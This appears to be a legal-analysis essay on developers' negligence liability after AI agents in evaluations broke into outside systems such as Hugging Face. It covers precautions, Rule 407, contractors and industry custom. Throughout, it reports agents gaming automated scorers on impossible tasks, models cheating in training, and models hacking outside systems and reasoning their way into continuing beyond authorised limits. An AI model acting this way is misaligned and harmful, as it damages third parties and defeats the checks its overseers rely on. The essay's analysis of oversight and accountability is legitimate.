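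No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR found that many agents with impossible tasks were trying to fool the automated scorer, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. But if OpenAI had removed every task that no model had solved, it would also have lost the ones best able to show that a new model was more capable than earlier ones.

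### Checking the connection and the instructions

The simplest precaution was to confirm that Anthropic's tests were offline. The company first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If an incident costs its victims $2 million, the expected harm from an evaluation with 1,000 runs is

1,000 × (3 ÷ 141,006) × $2 million ≈ $43,000.

An engineer could probably check the connection for much less. This rate comes from hindsight, but the check would have been worth its cost even if the risk had seemed several times smaller. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which largely settles causation.

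Clearer instructions are a more doubtful precaution. Anthropic initially thought that its models would probably not have gone online if the instructions had explained what was off limits. Its later experiments supported this for Claude Opus 4.7, which continued its attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 responded differently, taking a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a recreated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Clearer instructions might therefore have protected one victim but not another.

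The company also corrected its account of the causes. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. After further study, it wrote that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its earlier publications about its models had described milder forms of both problems. A plaintiff could use those publications to show that the company had reason not to rely on a model to stop itself.

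Another inexpensive precaution, a working way for the model to abort its task, might have prevented the January incident. According to Anthropic's preliminary assessment, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort, though the company had not yet studied that incident in depth.

### Whether a jury may hear about later repairs

Both companies changed their practices after the intrusions. OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and testing and put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that each test is sealed, to state the test's limits and to monitor it live.

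A plaintiff can't use these changes to prove negligence, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of later precautions for that purpose, and California has a similar rule. Without such rules, companies might put off repairs for fear of helping the people who sue them. A judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. OpenAI could therefore keep some of it out by conceding that it could have monitored the tests and arguing only that it had no reason to.

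The rule applies only to measures taken after the harm, so it would not cover the repairs OpenAI made on July 5 and 6, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Many courts also distinguish between a repair and the investigation that led to it. Jurors might then hear the company's account of the warnings in May and June, but not its list of improvements. Its claim that the new monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early is hard to classify, because it is both a finding about the incident and a description of an improvement.

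Most federal courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures, so someone suing Meta could try to offer Anthropic's new requirements for outside testers as evidence. The judge might still exclude them as irrelevant if they came after the accident.

The rule would give much less protection in a case about a later accident. If a model broke into a hospital's systems during a test in 2027, the changes from August 2026 would predate the harm, and the hospital could cite them as the practice of two leading developers. A rival developer without live monitoring would then face Hand's narrower argument from *The T.J. Hooper*, that some firms had taken the precaution and were right to do so.

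### A contractor's mistake and a financial loss

Meta blamed its contractor, Irregular. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given the model internet access. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of legal fault.

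A company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it remains liable for its own. The law makes exceptions for unusually dangerous work, and a plaintiff could argue that a hacking test with a powerful model qualifies. She may not need an exception, because Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, and the company could have checked whether this was true.

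Judge Posner's decision in *Rodi Yachts* helps Anthropic somewhat. Just as the barge owner could rely on the dock's inspections, a developer could rely on an experienced testing company to seal the environment. But the case did not decide what the two businesses owed to strangers, and checking a connection twice takes very little effort.

The type of loss may be a greater obstacle. The victims' main losses were probably confidential data, staff time and the cost of securing their systems. Choi notes that courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial losses. If a model deleted a company's records, the company could argue that this was property damage, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. Hugging Face may also have a contract claim, because OpenAI was its customer and their contract might cover unauthorised access.

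Some victims could also bear part of the blame. Anthropic said its models had used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. In most states, a victim's carelessness reduces the damages but doesn't necessarily defeat the claim. That carelessness wouldn't excuse a developer for letting an attack reach the victim.

Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That could matter to a prosecutor, but someone can be negligent without meaning any harm. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

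### A shared custom or a shared supplier

One contractor, Irregular, accounts for much of the similarity between the four companies. It took part in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and Willison also links it to an incident at OpenAI. If a contractor repeats one mistake for several clients, the number of clients is weak evidence of how carefully each of them normally works. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this explanation, because it began in OpenAI's own test environment. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described its incident involving Irregular as separate from that attack.

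Companies' reliance on the same contractor can still show that they all neglected the same check. Anthropic didn't know that its tests had internet access until it reviewed the records in July. If Meta and Google also accepted Irregular's setup without checking it, the three companies had the same practice, even if none of them had written it down. Their contracts, checklists and correspondence with Irregular would show whether they did.

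The reports contain better evidence of a custom in how developers supervised their tests. Anthropic describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that protect its released models. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents rather than research. Both companies therefore supervised some ordinary uses of their models more closely than experiments in which they had deliberately removed the safeguards. A jury could call that practice careless, although evidence from two companies may not show what the whole industry does.

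Pure coincidence is unlikely, since the models also had similar weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating partly caused its incidents, and OpenAI found that its models had also learned to cheat in training. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so a misconfigured environment can't explain that incident.

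Companies other than these four may also have had a problem. Anthropic found its intrusions because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed one. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have better controls, or it may not have searched.

### What developers say about competition

If a developer defended its testing by pointing to industry practice, a plaintiff could cite developers' own statements about the pressure to move fast. In its August 31 post, Anthropic called for processes to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". It wanted the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. It added that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination.

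In a suit against Anthropic, a court could generally admit these statements as the company's own. They would be less useful against Google or Meta, because one company can't make admissions for another. They would mainly help explain why a common practice might be too lax, as in the earlier example of developers that each lose money by adding a precaution alone.

But these statements are about the pace of AI development, and a developer could check an internet connection without its rivals' agreement. Jurors who heard only that the industry was in a race might blame competition for an ordinary mistake. The plaintiff would need evidence that haste led to this omission, such as a message showing that a manager refused an engineer's request for time to check the environment.

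In its post, Anthropic admits more specifically that by spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It did this without waiting for its competitors, so another developer would struggle to claim that such a freeze was impossible. The freeze also helps Anthropic, because it shows the company giving up speed for safety. However, Anthropic acknowledges that a separate security effort it began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

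A defendant might cite the letter to argue that it would have moved more slowly if everyone else had. That could be a reasonable answer to a claim that it should have delayed a new model for a year, but it is a poor answer to one that it should have taken an afternoon to check a test.

### What a jury would need to hear

Jurors in these cases would judge only the companies in front of them, and would have to consider the whole industry only if a defendant argued that its precautions were normal. The largest incident is not the best test of industry custom, because a jury could find OpenAI negligent based on what the company learned in May, June and July, without deciding anything about Anthropic or Google. The failure to check whether a test was offline would raise the question of custom more directly if most developers had left that check to their contractors.

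To reject that custom, the jury would need evidence of what developers did before the accident. Public disclosures aren't enough, because each company chose what to reveal. The plaintiff would have to obtain records or testimony from several competitors, including some that have reported no intrusions. If none had routinely checked its contractors' environments, she would have to argue that the check was inexpensive and that skipping it was obviously dangerous.

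Jurors would also need to hear why the developers omitted the precaution. They should give some deference to a company that had tried live monitoring and found that false alarms ruined its tests, but much less to one that had never considered whether its contractor's environment was sealed, because that company's practice would reflect no judgment.

METR's investigation would not supply this evidence. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the company's safeguards worked and the company's plans for improvement, and the investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and a lawyer would surely raise this in cross-examination. The plaintiff would need an expert who had access to the test environments and was independent enough to criticise several companies at once.

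The defence could still win if it found a developer that had sealed its tests, checked them and monitored them live, and whose agents had got out anyway. That would suggest the precautions the defendant omitted would not have prevented the harm. This argument might be serious in a case against OpenAI, whose agents found flaws that nobody had reported, but it would not help a developer whose test was connected to the internet by mistake.
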